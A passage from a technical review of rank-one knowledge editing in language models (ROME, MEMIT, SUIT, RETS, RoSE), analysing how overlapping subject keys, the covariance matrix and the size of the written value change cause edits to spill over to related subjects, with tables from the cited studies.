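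Key drift mainly harms generalization, because rewording a question about the Eiffel Tower moves the tower's incoming key and lowers its p. The Louvre's p stays the same, since it depends on k* and the Louvre's own key, neither of which has moved. In the two-dimensional example, rewording cut the tower's share from 1 to 0.8 and left the Louvre's at 0.5. The Louvre's key also drifts with wording, but that can lower its overlap with the tower as easily as raise it.

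Drift can lead to spillover indirectly if an editing method compensates for it with a larger d, which also increases the edit's effect on every neighbour. ROME isn't designed to do this, because its search for v* doesn't involve k*.

One complication is that the neighbourhood score, in the last column of the table, also falls with depth, by almost 11 points between layers 5 and 15. He et al. didn't measure the overlap between different subjects or the length of d at each layer, and either could explain the fall. The neighbourhood score levels off after layer 15, while the score on rephrased questions drops most steeply between layers 15 and 20, which suggests that drift isn't the main cause of the fall in the neighbourhood score.

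### What subjects' keys have in common

The average over prefixes also keeps whatever the Eiffel Tower's key shares with the keys of other subjects. Some of this may just mark the end of a proper name. This shared part makes k* a poor identifier, and *SUIT* tries to remove it. Including it isn't strictly an estimation error, because the tower's real keys contain it too.

The procedure starts with 10,000 subjects from PARAREL, a dataset of facts derived from Wikidata. Their keys, each an average over prefixes, form the columns of a matrix K. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of K yields perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … in order of their energy, which is the sum of the squared lengths of the keys' projections onto each direction. SUIT takes as many of the leading directions as it needs to reach a set fraction of the total energy, 0.4 for LLaMA-3 and 0.6 for GPT-J and Qwen2.5. With those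 directions as the columns of U, the new key is

k′ = k* − UUᵀk*

It may seem odd that the leading directions should be the ones that fail to distinguish subjects. In principal component analysis, which uses the same decomposition, they are the directions in which the data vary most. The difference is that principal component analysis first subtracts the mean and SUIT doesn't. For any direction u of length 1, with μ the mean key,

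average of (uᵀk)² = variance of uᵀk + (uᵀμ)²

A direction in which every key has the same large value has no variance, but the second term gives it a lot of energy. For example, if every subject's key has a 10 in the first component and a 3 in one other component unique to that subject, the first component holds 100/109, or 92%, of the energy. With thousands of subjects, u₁ points almost exactly along the first component.

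If C is replaced by the identity matrix, two different subjects in this example have a p of 0.92. Removing the first component from k* lowers another subject's p to 0. The edited subject still receives all of d, even though its real keys contain the component that SUIT removed from the trigger, because k′ is perpendicular to that component and so k′ᵀk* equals k′ᵀk′. With a weighting other than the identity, as in SUIT itself, this holds only approximately.

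The leading directions may include some that are not common to all subjects, because the first term in the equation also contributes to a direction's energy. For example, a direction that separates people from places could have enough energy to be removed. All people would have similar values along it, so removing it might reduce spillover between similar subjects, but would also discard information that distinguishes a person from a place.

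The variance measurements do not rule this out. *SUIT* took keys for 5,000 subjects from each of two other datasets and split each key into its removed and retained parts.

| Dataset | Variance of the removed part | Variance of the retained part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact | 2.041 | 5.269 |
| zsRE | 1.333 | 5.938 |

The retained part varies 2.6 times as much as the removed part on CounterFact and 4.5 times as much on zsRE. That fits the idea of a shared component, although the removed part still holds 28% of the combined variance on CounterFact. The retained part has many more directions in which to vary, so its total variance would tend to be larger even if each removed direction distinguished subjects quite well.

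A second measurement bears more directly on spillover. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3 in batches of 100, *SUIT* passed only the shared part of each key through the update and compared the result with the full change in output. The figures below are ratios of squared lengths at the first edited layer. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, restricts updates to directions nearly absent from the keys of protected facts.

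| Prompt | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used for the edit | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.004 |
| Reworded | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

Under MEMIT and AlphaEdit, an edit affects a neighbour largely through the component that the neighbour's key shares with other subjects' keys. The effect on the edited subject depends much less on this shared component, as we would expect if the component carries spillover.

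For a single rank-one edit, p is the sum of a shared contribution and a specific one, and the ratio would be the *square* of the shared contribution's fraction of p. These ratios therefore can't be read directly as the percentage of p that is shared. A ratio of 0.68 would mean that about 82% of p was shared, and 0.28 would mean about 53%. With 1,000 edits that add different vectors, this conversion is only a rough guide.

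The ratios also don't measure how large the change was. A neighbour that received 1% of d, all of it through the shared part, would have a ratio of 1 and no visible damage. AlphaEdit has a higher ratio than MEMIT on neighbourhood prompts, yet it preserved slightly more of the neighbours' answers in the same setting (31.0% against 28.2%). SUIT's own low ratio is close to guaranteed because its trigger leaves out the shared part by design.

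Varying how much SUIT removes gives better evidence. On LLaMA-3, specificity rose steadily as the energy threshold increased, while efficacy and generalization held up at first and then declined. The trends were the same but weaker on GPT-J and Qwen2.5. SUIT's ablation supports the same conclusion, since most of the gain in specificity came from the changed key. The eventual decline in efficacy and generalization suggests that the leading directions also contain something the edit depends on, as expected from the variance figures.

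*SUIT* compared the vectors in the edited and unedited models, token by token, over a paragraph from a news dataset. The changes were most noticeable at the last tokens of names, such as "ner" in "Donner", which also fits this account. All three methods showed this pattern, but it was weakest with SUIT.

### Reading the key at a later token

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Also Knows*, read the key at the last token of the relation instead of the last token of the subject. In "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of", that token is "of". By then the model has processed both the subject and the relation, so in principle the key can represent the whole fact.

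ROME damages other facts about the edited subject, and editing at the relation token was meant to avoid this. In one example, ROME changed Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, and the edited model then named Shanghai Shenhua as his club. After an edit at the relation token, the model still answered FC Barcelona.

The drawback is that the key for "speaker of" is much the same whoever the subject is. *Relation Also Knows* counters this with a subject constraint, which adds the relation-token keys of prompts about other subjects to C. Directions in which those keys are large then count for less in the trigger. The method with this constraint is called RETS, and the results come from 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J.

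| Model | Edit | Neighbourhood score | Other facts about the subject | Generalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78.6 | 100.0 | 24.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76.0 | 41.1 | 96.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation token, no constraint | 35.1 | 86.9 | 67.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation token, with constraint (RETS) | 68.6 | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| GPT-J | None | 83.7 | 100.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79.4 | 48.5 | 99.0 |
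| GPT-J | Relation token, no constraint | 23.7 | 90.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-J | Relation token, with constraint (RETS) | 65.5 | 83.3 | 74.2 |

Without the constraint, the edited GPT-J prefers the newly written answer on about three-quarters of neighbourhood prompts. The keys of different subjects are too similar at this token, so even an accurate k* doesn't distinguish Messi from other subjects. The averaging isn't the problem, since the method still uses several prefixed prompts.

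The gap between ROME and the relation-token edits has causes besides the choice of token. The relation-token edits also change a later layer, 36 in GPT-2 XL, and a change written at the last token of the prompt reaches the next-word prediction without attention having to carry it there. Its effect on the answer, g, may therefore be larger.

The comparison with and without the constraint is cleaner because both use the same token and layer. The constraint changes only the matrix that weights the keys, which should leave v* and d unchanged. It raises the neighbourhood score by 33.5 points on GPT-2 XL and 41.8 on GPT-J, so changing the trigger alone can prevent a lot of spillover when keys overlap this much. Even with the constraint, RETS scores 7.4 points below ROME on GPT-2 XL and 13.9 points below it on GPT-J.

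## How much the keys of similar subjects overlap

ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, where the keys of different subjects should differ far more than they do at the end of a relation. The more similar the keys for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are, the more of an edit written for the Eiffel Tower also applies to the Louvre.

### What C guarantees on ordinary text

Part of the answer follows from the formula for p, before anyone measures a subject's key. Suppose that C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. Averaging p² over the same text then gives

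average of p² = 1 / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The denominator is the squared length of the whitened k*. Over ordinary tokens, kᵀC⁻¹k averages exactly n, the number of components in a key, because that average is the trace of C⁻¹C. In GPT-2 XL, n is 6,400, so an edit whose key has this average squared length gives ordinary tokens a p of around ±1/√6400, or ±0.0125. If the full written change shifts a logit by 10, the change at such a token shifts it by about an eighth of a logit.

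After reweighting by C, overlaps will cluster near zero for almost any collection of keys, so this clustering is weak evidence that a model gives different subjects distinct keys. Pairs whose overlap is far from zero matter more. Names may also overlap more with other names than with ordinary words, and an average over all tokens would hide that.

### A sharp peak with long tails

Hu and colleagues measured p between subjects in 11 models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama-2, GPT-J, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B. They randomly picked 128 of the CounterFact facts that every model completes correctly and recorded each subject's key in every layer. Since p is asymmetric, this gives 16,256 values per layer, excluding each subject's overlap with itself.

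In every layer of every model, the overlap values formed a sharp peak at zero with heavy tails. The peak grew sharper as models grew larger, which Hu and colleagues tracked using kurtosis (the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance). Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families and to fall towards the later layers. They conclude that larger models store facts with less overlap, and that later layers store them with more.

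Kurtosis is an awkward measure of overlap because doubling every overlap leaves it unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 14 of the 16,256 values equal 1 and the rest scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The kurtosis is about 78. Shrinking the scatter to 0.01, the kind of change Hu and colleagues infer for larger models, raises it to about 930. But removing half of the 1s while keeping the scatter at 0.05 lowers it to about 52, even though this also reduces overlap. The trend with size probably reflects a narrower peak, since the plotted distributions also narrow. Some narrowing is expected anyway, because larger models have longer keys and 1/√n is smaller. The trend with depth could just mean that later layers have fewer extreme pairs.

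If the keys of similar subjects overlap less in larger models, edits to those models should also spill over less. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues compared model sizes on CounterFact+ and couldn't tell whether the specificity problems of ROME and MEMIT would disappear in extremely large models, partly because the unedited models' specificity also improved with size.

### Names that end alike

The individual pairs in the tail are more informative than its shape. Hu and colleagues list the 20 pairs with the highest overlap in the first layer (layer 0) of four models. The table gives some of them, with the edited subject first.

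| Edited subject | Other subject | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vladimir Mayakovsky | Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Patrick Rambaud | Pierre Trabaud | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 | Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov | Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000 | Windows Vista | 0.68 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.07 |

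Hu and colleagues attribute these overlaps to similar meanings. For example, Mayakovsky and Bukovsky were both native Russian speakers. Hu and colleagues also note that it is odd for Apple and Microsoft products to share a key.

Spelling explains the list better. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky both end in "ovsky", Rambaud and Trabaud in "baud", and the two operating systems in ".1". GPT-J's design makes this effect extreme in layer 0. Attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so the layer 0 MLP receives only the current token's embedding. The key there depends only on the last token, so any two names with the same last token have identical keys and a p of exactly 1, whatever they refer to.

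In GPT-2, attention runs before the MLP, so even the first layer's key can reflect some of the earlier words. That would explain why the keys of "Windows 2000" and "Windows Vista" overlap by 0.68 in GPT-2 Small even though the names end differently. In GPT-J's list, 14 values are 1.00 and the next highest is 0.13, for "Windows 2000" and "Honda S2000". The difference in design between GPT-2 and GPT-J would produce a gap like this at any model size, though Hu and colleagues take it as a sign that larger models draw finer distinctions. Comparing models within one family avoids this difference in design.

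Two of the 14 values compare the University of Washington with itself, because it appears in the sample twice, with two wordings of the same fact. Four others compare Afghanistan with the Kingdom of Afghanistan and Croatia with the Independent State of Croatia.

Hu and colleagues infer that an edit in layer 0 giving Mayakovsky French as his native language would make the model answer "French" for Bukovsky as well. Bukovsky's last token would receive the whole written change. But by the layers where MEMIT edits GPT-J, attention may have added the rest of the name to the key. Hu and colleagues found non-zero overlaps in those layers too, but they name the overlapping pairs only for layer 0, so it is an open question how much the keys of two Russian writers still overlap at an edited layer.

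### The closest match in 80 million tokens

To find the worst cases of overlap, Yan and colleagues ran LLaMA-2 over about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They treated the text up to each token as a prefix and compared the key at its end with the keys of CounterFact subjects. For each subject, they removed prefixes that contained the subject's own token and kept the ten with the closest keys.

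Their scores aren't divided the way p is, but they can be roughly converted. LLaMA-2 7B's keys have 11,008 components, so if C is an average over tokens, an ordinary key's score with itself averages 11,008. The last column shows their scores divided by that number.

| CounterFact subject | The closest text ends with | Score | Rough p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emmitt Smith | "Kevin Millwood, Tom Glavine" | 8,469.9 | 0.77 |
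| East China Normal University | "Gongyi city in Gongxian County" | 6,798.2 | 0.62 |
| Michael Jordan | "career assists. Kobe" | 3,898.8 | 0.35 |
| BMW Z3 | "The Toyota Celica" | 3,570.2 | 0.32 |
| Pasquale Di Sabatino | "Giovanni Costanzio Caracciolo" | 2,190.6 | 0.20 |

These fractions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because a name's score with itself may be far from the average. Names are rarer than ordinary words, and C⁻¹ amplifies rare directions, so the true overlaps are probably smaller.

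The largest of 80 million values would be high even by chance. If p followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√11,008, the largest value would be about 5.6 standard deviations from zero, or 0.05. All five overlaps are well above that. Even if each subject scored four times the average with itself, the overlaps would range from 0.05 to 0.19, while the expected maximum would be about 0.03. So the heavy tail that Hu and colleagues found in 128 names also seems to exist in running text, and the number of values searched doesn't explain it alone.

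The matches have different things in common with their subjects. Jordan and Kobe Bryant were both basketball stars, and the BMW and the Toyota are both cars. But Emmitt Smith, who played American football, is paired with Tom Glavine, a baseball pitcher, and the text closest to a university in Shanghai gives the location of a place in another province. Few of these matches would be neighbours in CounterFact's sense.

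The Jordan match is also less damaging than it looks, because the closest text stops at "Kobe" and facts about Kobe Bryant should mostly depend on the key at the end of "Bryant". Yan and colleagues say that editing these subjects would inevitably affect the output on the matching texts. This is true of the edited matrix's output, but the model's answer needn't change.

Such matches are compatible with the 96.1% locality of ROME edits to LLaMA-2 7B in the same study. Ten matches in 80 million tokens is about one in eight million, and the neighbours in the test may not include any of them.

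### Nearly perpendicular on average

Liu and colleagues report almost no overlap between the keys of different subjects in the same space. Using 200 samples from S2RKE, a benchmark with several facts about each subject, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average stayed near zero across layers 7 to 11 of the 7B Qwen model and in two layers of Qwen2.5-14B.

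This doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues, because a few extreme pairs barely change an average over many. The 20 highest overlaps in GPT-2 Small range from 0.61 to 1.00, but together they add only about 0.001 to the average over all 16,256 values. A model could therefore have an average overlap near zero even if an edit to one Russian writer carried over almost fully to another.

Cosine similarity, which ignores C, can also differ greatly from p. In the last layer of Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B, Hu and colleagues found that the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but the angles between the original keys did not. Liu and colleagues measured original keys in much earlier layers, where the keys do seem nearly perpendicular on average.

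Even so, 0.04 is well above what random directions would give. A key in Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 components, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.007, as often negative as positive. An average of 0.04 over many pairs means that the keys tend to point slightly in the same direction, as they would if they had a shared component. If each key were a common part plus a part independent of every other subject, the common part would account for about 4% of a key's squared length in the Qwen model and 11% in the Llama model.

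*EAMET* (2025), a method for making many edits at once, relies on a similar claim. It measures the interaction between two edits with k_jᵀ(Σkkᵀ)⁻¹k_i, where the sum runs over the keys in the batch, and treats it as negligible for different subjects because their keys are nearly perpendicular. But this coefficient can also be zero for keys that aren't perpendicular. For example, it is zero in a batch of two keys with a cosine of 0.5 (using a pseudoinverse, since the sum has no ordinary inverse). A small coefficient shows that neither key is redundant given the rest of the batch, and it doesn't cover unedited neighbours, because their keys aren't in the batch.

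Keys can overlap more when subjects are closely related. Liu and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.5 between the keys of "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16". The two names end differently, so a shared ending can't fully explain the overlap. After they edited a model to output Elon Musk as the person who released the iPhone 16, it also output Musk when asked who had released the iPhone 11.

This is the clearest published example of the process the formula predicts, with both a measured overlap and a wrong answer about the similar subject. But it covers only one pair, chosen because the names are so alike. Liu and colleagues also plot the similarity between the two Presidents Bush, but they don't report how editing one affects the other.

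The distribution of p between edited subjects and their CounterFact neighbours, at the layer where ROME edits, matters most for spillover, but none of these three studies measured it. Hu et al. and Liu et al. compared subjects without selecting neighbours, apart from a few hand-picked pairs, and Yan et al. searched for extremes. Neighbours share a relation and an answer, so their keys probably overlap more than those of random pairs and less than those of two iPhone models.

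### Whether the covariance matrix is redundant

The formula includes C to keep an edit away from the directions in which ordinary keys are large. Liu and colleagues' editor, RoSE, uses the identity matrix instead, because they think different subjects' keys barely overlap.

This is reasonable for arbitrary subjects and a single edit. With the identity in place of C, p is the cosine of the two keys multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. If the cosine is 0.04 and the lengths are equal, the other subject receives 4% of the written change. If the full change amounts to 10 logits, the other subject receives 0.4 logits, which is too little to overturn a margin of 3.

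The locality scores fit this. On S2RKE's ordinary statements with Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT scored 72.8 and MEMIT-Merge, a variant that finds one joint value for all the edits to a subject, scored 72.0. Both use C. RoSE scored 71.9 with the identity. Liu and colleagues also tested the editors on prompts phrased as instructions, with these results for locality:

| Model | Unedited | MEMIT-Merge, with C | RoSE, with the identity |
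| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 65.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.0 | 64.9 | 64.8 |

RoSE loses at least twice as much as MEMIT-Merge in each row, but never more than one point. The comparison doesn't isolate C, because RoSE also finds its value differently, by combining gradients from several wordings of each fact. The bigger limitation is that the test uses unrelated facts, so it can't show anything about the Louvre. In one case, the edits concern Imo State and the locality question asks where Bavaria is. If hardly any answers change with either editor, the test can't show much about the effect of C either.

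The iPhone case does involve similar subjects, and the edit spilled over both with C and with the identity. This shows only that C didn't protect this pair. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing C makes things no worse for such pairs, but a single wrong answer can't establish that. If the answer flips whenever p exceeds 0.3, it flips at both 0.35 and 0.6, so C might have greatly reduced the overlap without keeping the answer correct.

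Their theoretical argument goes further, claiming that a new subject's key lies in the null space of C because it is nearly perpendicular to the keys of other subjects. The null space contains the directions in which no ordinary key has any component. An edit triggered only by such a direction would not affect any ordinary key, whatever matrix the editor used.

This step doesn't follow. A key k lies in the null space only if kᵀCk, the average of (kᵀkᵢ)² over the ordinary keys kᵢ, is zero. An average of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so k would have to be exactly perpendicular to every ordinary key. Low cosines aren't enough, because many small overlaps can add up. For example, if 10,000 ordinary keys each point along their own axis, a new key made of equal parts of all of them has a cosine of only 0.01 with each one, yet it lies entirely in the space they span.

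The measured cosines are evidence against this. In the Qwen model, an average cosine of 0.04 means the average squared cosine is at least 0.0016. Keys there have 18,944 components, so for a direction in which they have average energy, the figure would be about 1/18,944, or 0.00005. If keys have similar lengths, the typical subject's key therefore points in a direction where other subjects' keys have at least 30 times the average energy. In the Llama model, with a cosine of 0.11 and 14,336 components, the factor is at least 170. The factors for C itself may differ, because C comes from all kinds of Wikipedia tokens and these comparisons are between subjects. But a key that shares a direction with other subjects' keys is unlikely to lie in the null space, and C⁻¹ has the most overlap to remove in such directions.

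Liu and colleagues also describe how C is supposed to protect other facts. Whitening removes the correlations between components across the whole collection of keys, so the whitened keys of two independent concepts should have a dot product near zero. This reasoning depends on the concepts being independent. The iPhone 11 and the iPhone 16 aren't, and whitening the collection doesn't make their keys perpendicular.

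### Whether overlap predicts which answers change

If key overlap causes spillover, an edit should change the answers of the neighbours with the highest p, at least when the neighbours' margins are similar. No published study appears to have tested this directly for single ROME edits, by measuring p for each neighbour and then checking which answers changed. *PersonaEdit* (August 2026), which selects samples for personalized editing, still only hypothesized a link between similar hidden states at the last subject token and the locality of edits.

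Of the several studies near this question, *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) comes closest. It scores pairs of facts by the cosine similarity of their internal representations, and uses the score to predict ripple effects, meaning unintended changes to other facts after an edit. The score covers seemingly unrelated facts as well as facts about the edited entity. It differs from p because it leaves out C⁻¹ and compares representations of facts rather than the keys that ROME uses for their subjects. Two facts about similar subjects could score highly for reasons unrelated to the edited matrix.

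*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) compares keys, but it measures whether the first of two MEMIT edits survives the second, and the high similarities come from editing the same subject twice. Wang and colleagues correlated several measurements with specificity failure, including a cosine similarity that had almost no correlation with it (0.02 and −0.15 in their two tests). That cosine compares a hidden state before and after the edit rather than two subjects, and their prompts all mention the edited subject, so the weak correlation isn't evidence against key overlap.

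Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*. They trained small GPT-2-architecture models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on invented facts linking 200 entities through 50 relations. Each fact had three tokens: subject, relation, object. In one set of facts, all pairs of entities were equally likely to be linked. In the other, a few entities had many links and most had few, which is closer to the real world. The models learned about 99% of the facts. Takahashi and colleagues then used ROME on the first layer to link a subject to an entity introduced for the edit.

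Multiplying a key by the update matrix measures how strongly the update acts on that key. The table compares facts about the edited subject with facts that have the same relation but a different subject. The last column is the share of facts about other subjects for which the model still gave its original answer.

| Links between entities | Layers | Update, edited subject | Update, other subjects | Ratio | Other subjects' answers kept |
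| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 6 | 19.16 | 3.77 | 0.20 | 99.96% |
| Even | 12 | 8.42 | 5.33 | 0.63 | 99.75% |
| Even | 24 | 7.32 | 5.65 | 0.77 | 99.05% |
| Uneven | 6 | 6.37 | 3.06 | 0.48 | 99.86% |
| Uneven | 12 | 5.80 | 3.82 | 0.66 | 99.93% |
| Uneven | 24 | 5.87 | 4.70 | 0.80 | 99.80% |

By contrast, the model kept its answers for only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the edited subject. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the contrast to the stronger update on the edited subject's keys. This is plausible in the 6-layer model with even links, where the difference in update strength is large. It is much less plausible in the last row, where the update on other subjects is 80% as strong but only 0.2% of their answers are lost. If these values come from keys at the subject's token, the ratio is roughly the average p, so an average p of 0.8 left almost all answers about other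 subjects unchanged.

Large margins could explain this. The edit introduces a new entity as the answer, so the original answers probably led it by a wide margin for every subject before the edit. Suppose that the old answer leads by 20 logits everywhere and that the edit puts the new one 2.2 ahead for the edited subject. The full written change then shifts the gap by 22.2 logits, and another subject's answer changes only if its p exceeds 20/22.2, or 0.90. In real text the two answers may be much closer. "Rome" is a plausible location for a museum, so the Louvre's margin could be small enough for a far lower p to change the answer.

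The experiment's entities are also arbitrary tokens with random links, so no subjects are similar in the ordinary sense. The facts about other subjects share a relation with the edit but may have different answers.

Takahashi and colleagues looked for properties that predict damage, but the similarity between two subjects' keys wasn't one of them. When subjects had different numbers of links, the number of links a subject had correlated strongly with the accuracy lost by editing it, at 0.82 to 0.94. The damage falls almost entirely on facts about the edited subject, so editing a subject with more facts can damage more of them. Edits that moved the subject's hidden state further also tended to reduce accuracy more, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.71 in five of the six models and −0.05 in the sixth.

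Their remaining comparisons cover only facts about the edited subject. The facts whose answers changed had relations more similar to the edited one, and their final hidden states moved further for a given change in the subject's state. The second result is partly circular, because a changed answer normally requires a larger movement in the final state. Neither comparison involves another subject's key, so they cannot show whether the edit is more likely to change facts about the Louvre than facts about a museum whose key is further from the Eiffel Tower's.

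## What the value vector adds to spillover

The overlap coefficient p is the fraction of an edit that spills over to the Louvre. The harm from this spillover also depends on the written change d, and therefore on how ROME finds v*.

### What the search for v* rewards

To find v*, ROME puts a trial vector z in place of W's output at the end of "Eiffel Tower" and adjusts it to reduce

L(z) = −(1/N) Σ log P_z(new answer | xⱼ + prompt) + ω · KL

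P_z is the model's prediction with z in place, and the xⱼ are N different prefixes. KL is the divergence between the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" with and without z. For ROME, Wang and colleagues set ω to 0.0625 and take 20 steps. Common implementations also penalize and cap the length of the change, and stop early once the loss is low enough.

The first term pushes up the probability of "Rome". The prefixes keep z from depending on one particular context, but they can also make the change larger. Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 99% after nine prefixes and 20% after a tenth. The average probability is 91%, but the average loss is 0.17, almost all of it from the tenth prefix. The search continues until the probability after that prefix rises too, and every overlapping key then receives its share of the larger d.

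The KL term discourages changes to the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Eiffel Tower is. Papers compute the divergence in two directions. Yan and colleagues put the edited model's distribution first, which mainly penalizes new words that the original model thought unlikely, such as "Rome" after "Eiffel Tower is a". Wang and colleagues and *SUIT* put the original distribution first, which mainly penalizes the loss of likely words, such as "landmark". The two nearly agree when the change is small. With ω at 0.0625, the term is weak in either direction. A divergence of 0.8 adds only 0.05 to the loss, but in the second version it is enough for a word's probability to fall from near 100% to 45%.

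Weight decay penalizes the length of the change. *SUIT* gives this penalty as 0.5 times the squared length for the ordinary methods. By that formula, a change of length 1 would add 0.5 to the loss, ten times the total loss at which a common implementation stops. So either the code rescales the length first, or the search usually runs for its full number of steps.

To apply the cap, the code shrinks the change after each step if it is longer than a fixed multiple of the layer's original output. In *Editing Models Using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) Technique*, an exercise on GPT-2 Medium, shuciran sets that multiple to 3, so v* can be at most four times as long as the output it replaces. The search stops when the total loss falls below 0.05 or the steps run out. If the first term made up the whole loss, 0.05 would correspond to a probability of about 95% for "Rome".

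The search never runs the model on a prompt about another subject, such as the Louvre, and neither k* nor C appears in the loss. Two vectors that work equally well for the Eiffel Tower therefore get the same score, even if one would disrupt answers about the Louvre far more. The limits on length protect those answers only by shrinking the whole edit. The search could test for spillover directly by adding p·d at the end of "Louvre" and penalizing any change in the answer, but this would require choosing which neighbours to test.

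### How large the change needs to be

The change in output for every overlapping key is proportional to the size of d. In the simplified model, where effects scale with p, the edit needs a logit effect g = a + b, where a is the old answer's lead before the edit and b is the new answer's lead after it. The search's target probability determines b. The table continues the earlier example, in which "Paris" leads by 4 logits for the Eiffel Tower and 3 for the Louvre before the edit, and assumes that only the old and new answers matter.

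| Probability of "Rome" for the tower | Lead b | Effect g | Overlap above which the Louvre's answer flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.2 | 6.2 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 6.9 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 8.6 | 0.35 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 10.9 | 0.28 |

Raising the edited answer's probability from 90% to 99.9% makes little practical difference to that answer, but it nearly halves how much the Louvre's key can overlap with k* before the Louvre's answer changes too. The extra lead does help the edit work on reworded prompts whose keys match k* poorly.

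Real edits are at the high end of this range. Wang and colleagues' ROME edits gave the new answer an average probability of 99.4% on GPT-J. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, compared edited facts with the ones the model had learned in training. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 4.5%. The new answers averaged 87% after ROME edits and 61% after MEMIT edits. So ROME makes the model far more certain of the new fact than it was of the old one. (The figures for LLaMA-3.2 also rise, but only to 0.0002 after editing. That is too low for an answer the model is supposed to give, so there may be a tokenization problem.)

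A long d isn't necessarily a dangerous one, though. CounterFact neighbours share both the old and the new answer with the edited fact, so a neighbour's margin may be close to a. If it equals a, the neighbour flips when

p > a / (a + b)

With a = 4 and a target of 90%, the threshold is 0.65. With a = 8, d has to be longer, but the threshold rises to 0.78 because the neighbour's own answer is also harder to overturn. On this account, the surplus lead b causes the damage. The part of d that only cancels the old answer's lead is fairly harmless to neighbours that have the same answer with an equally large lead, but neighbours with a smaller lead are still at risk.

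Few published studies measure d's length, and none appears to report how it grows with the number of steps or the target probability. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps from 7 to 120 on 500 facts, and also varied the learning rate and ω, but they plotted edit success against specificity and didn't report d's length.

Holmov and colleagues measured how much the edited layer contributes directly to the answer's logit in GPT-2 XL. The contribution was 0.13 for original facts and 4.55 for facts edited with ROME, 35 times as much. This measurement counts only the part of the output that points towards the answer's output embedding, not the output's full length, so a long vector with no component in that direction would score zero.

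Wang and colleagues tested whether length predicts failure, but only on prompts that mention the edited subject. They correlated the length of the edited subject's hidden state, and the distance the edit had moved it, with the probability of the new answer where it didn't belong. Both correlations were 0.31 when the prompt asked about another relation of the edited subject, and 0.01 when the edited statement came before a question about a different subject. If the search lengthens d until each fact reaches a similar probability, a long d may mostly indicate that the old answer was hard to replace. That could explain why length doesn't matter more in these prompts, where the edited subject receives nearly all of d.

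### What the change contains

Two written changes of the same length can have very different effects on the model's answer about the Louvre. Yan and colleagues describe an edit as a patch that leaves the stored values in place and counters them with a new one. This description fits the Louvre well, because its old output remains in full and the answer changes only if the added p·d outweighs it.

Suppose that the full d shifts the answer by 10 logits, 7 from raising "Rome" and 3 from lowering "Paris". At an overlap of 0.5, the Louvre receives a shift of 5 logits. The Brandenburg Gate, with the same overlap, receives only 3.5, because lowering "Paris" does nothing to "Berlin". If both had margins of 4 logits, the Louvre would fail and the Brandenburg Gate wouldn't. CounterFact's neighbours are all like the Louvre in this respect, because they share the edited subject's original answer.

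The rest of d may affect neither word. In the simplified model, removing that part would shorten d without changing g, so it wouldn't reduce the spillover of "Rome" to the Louvre. But it would reduce other side effects, such as a rise in "Vatican", which the neighbourhood KL divergence can detect.

Real models normalize each vector before a layer processes it, which complicates this. If the Louvre's hidden state has length 10 and the edit adds a perpendicular part of length 5, the total length becomes 11.2, and normalization shrinks the original content by about 11%, including whatever identifies Paris. The edit can therefore weaken the neighbour's correct answer by adding content that has no direct effect on either answer.

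### Two learned directions in SUIT

*SUIT* tries to remove surplus content by building the value from only two directions. It works on the subject's hidden state h in the last edited layer. The search learns two vectors of length 1, w₁ for the new answer and w₂ for the old one, and the change is

δ′ = (hᵀw₂ − hᵀw₁)w₁ + (hᵀw₁ − hᵀw₂)w₂

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, this swaps h's components along them. For example, if h has 1 unit along w₁ and 6 along w₂, it ends up with 6 along w₁ and 1 along w₂. The loss is the negative log probability of the new answer plus 0.3 times (w₁ᵀw₂)², a penalty that pushes the two directions towards perpendicular. Raising the penalty's weight modestly improved specificity and slightly reduced generalization.

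*SUIT* drops the KL term and weight decay on the grounds that two dimensions are already a tight constraint. The formula does limit size. It simplifies to

δ′ = (hᵀw₂ − hᵀw₁)(w₁ − w₂)

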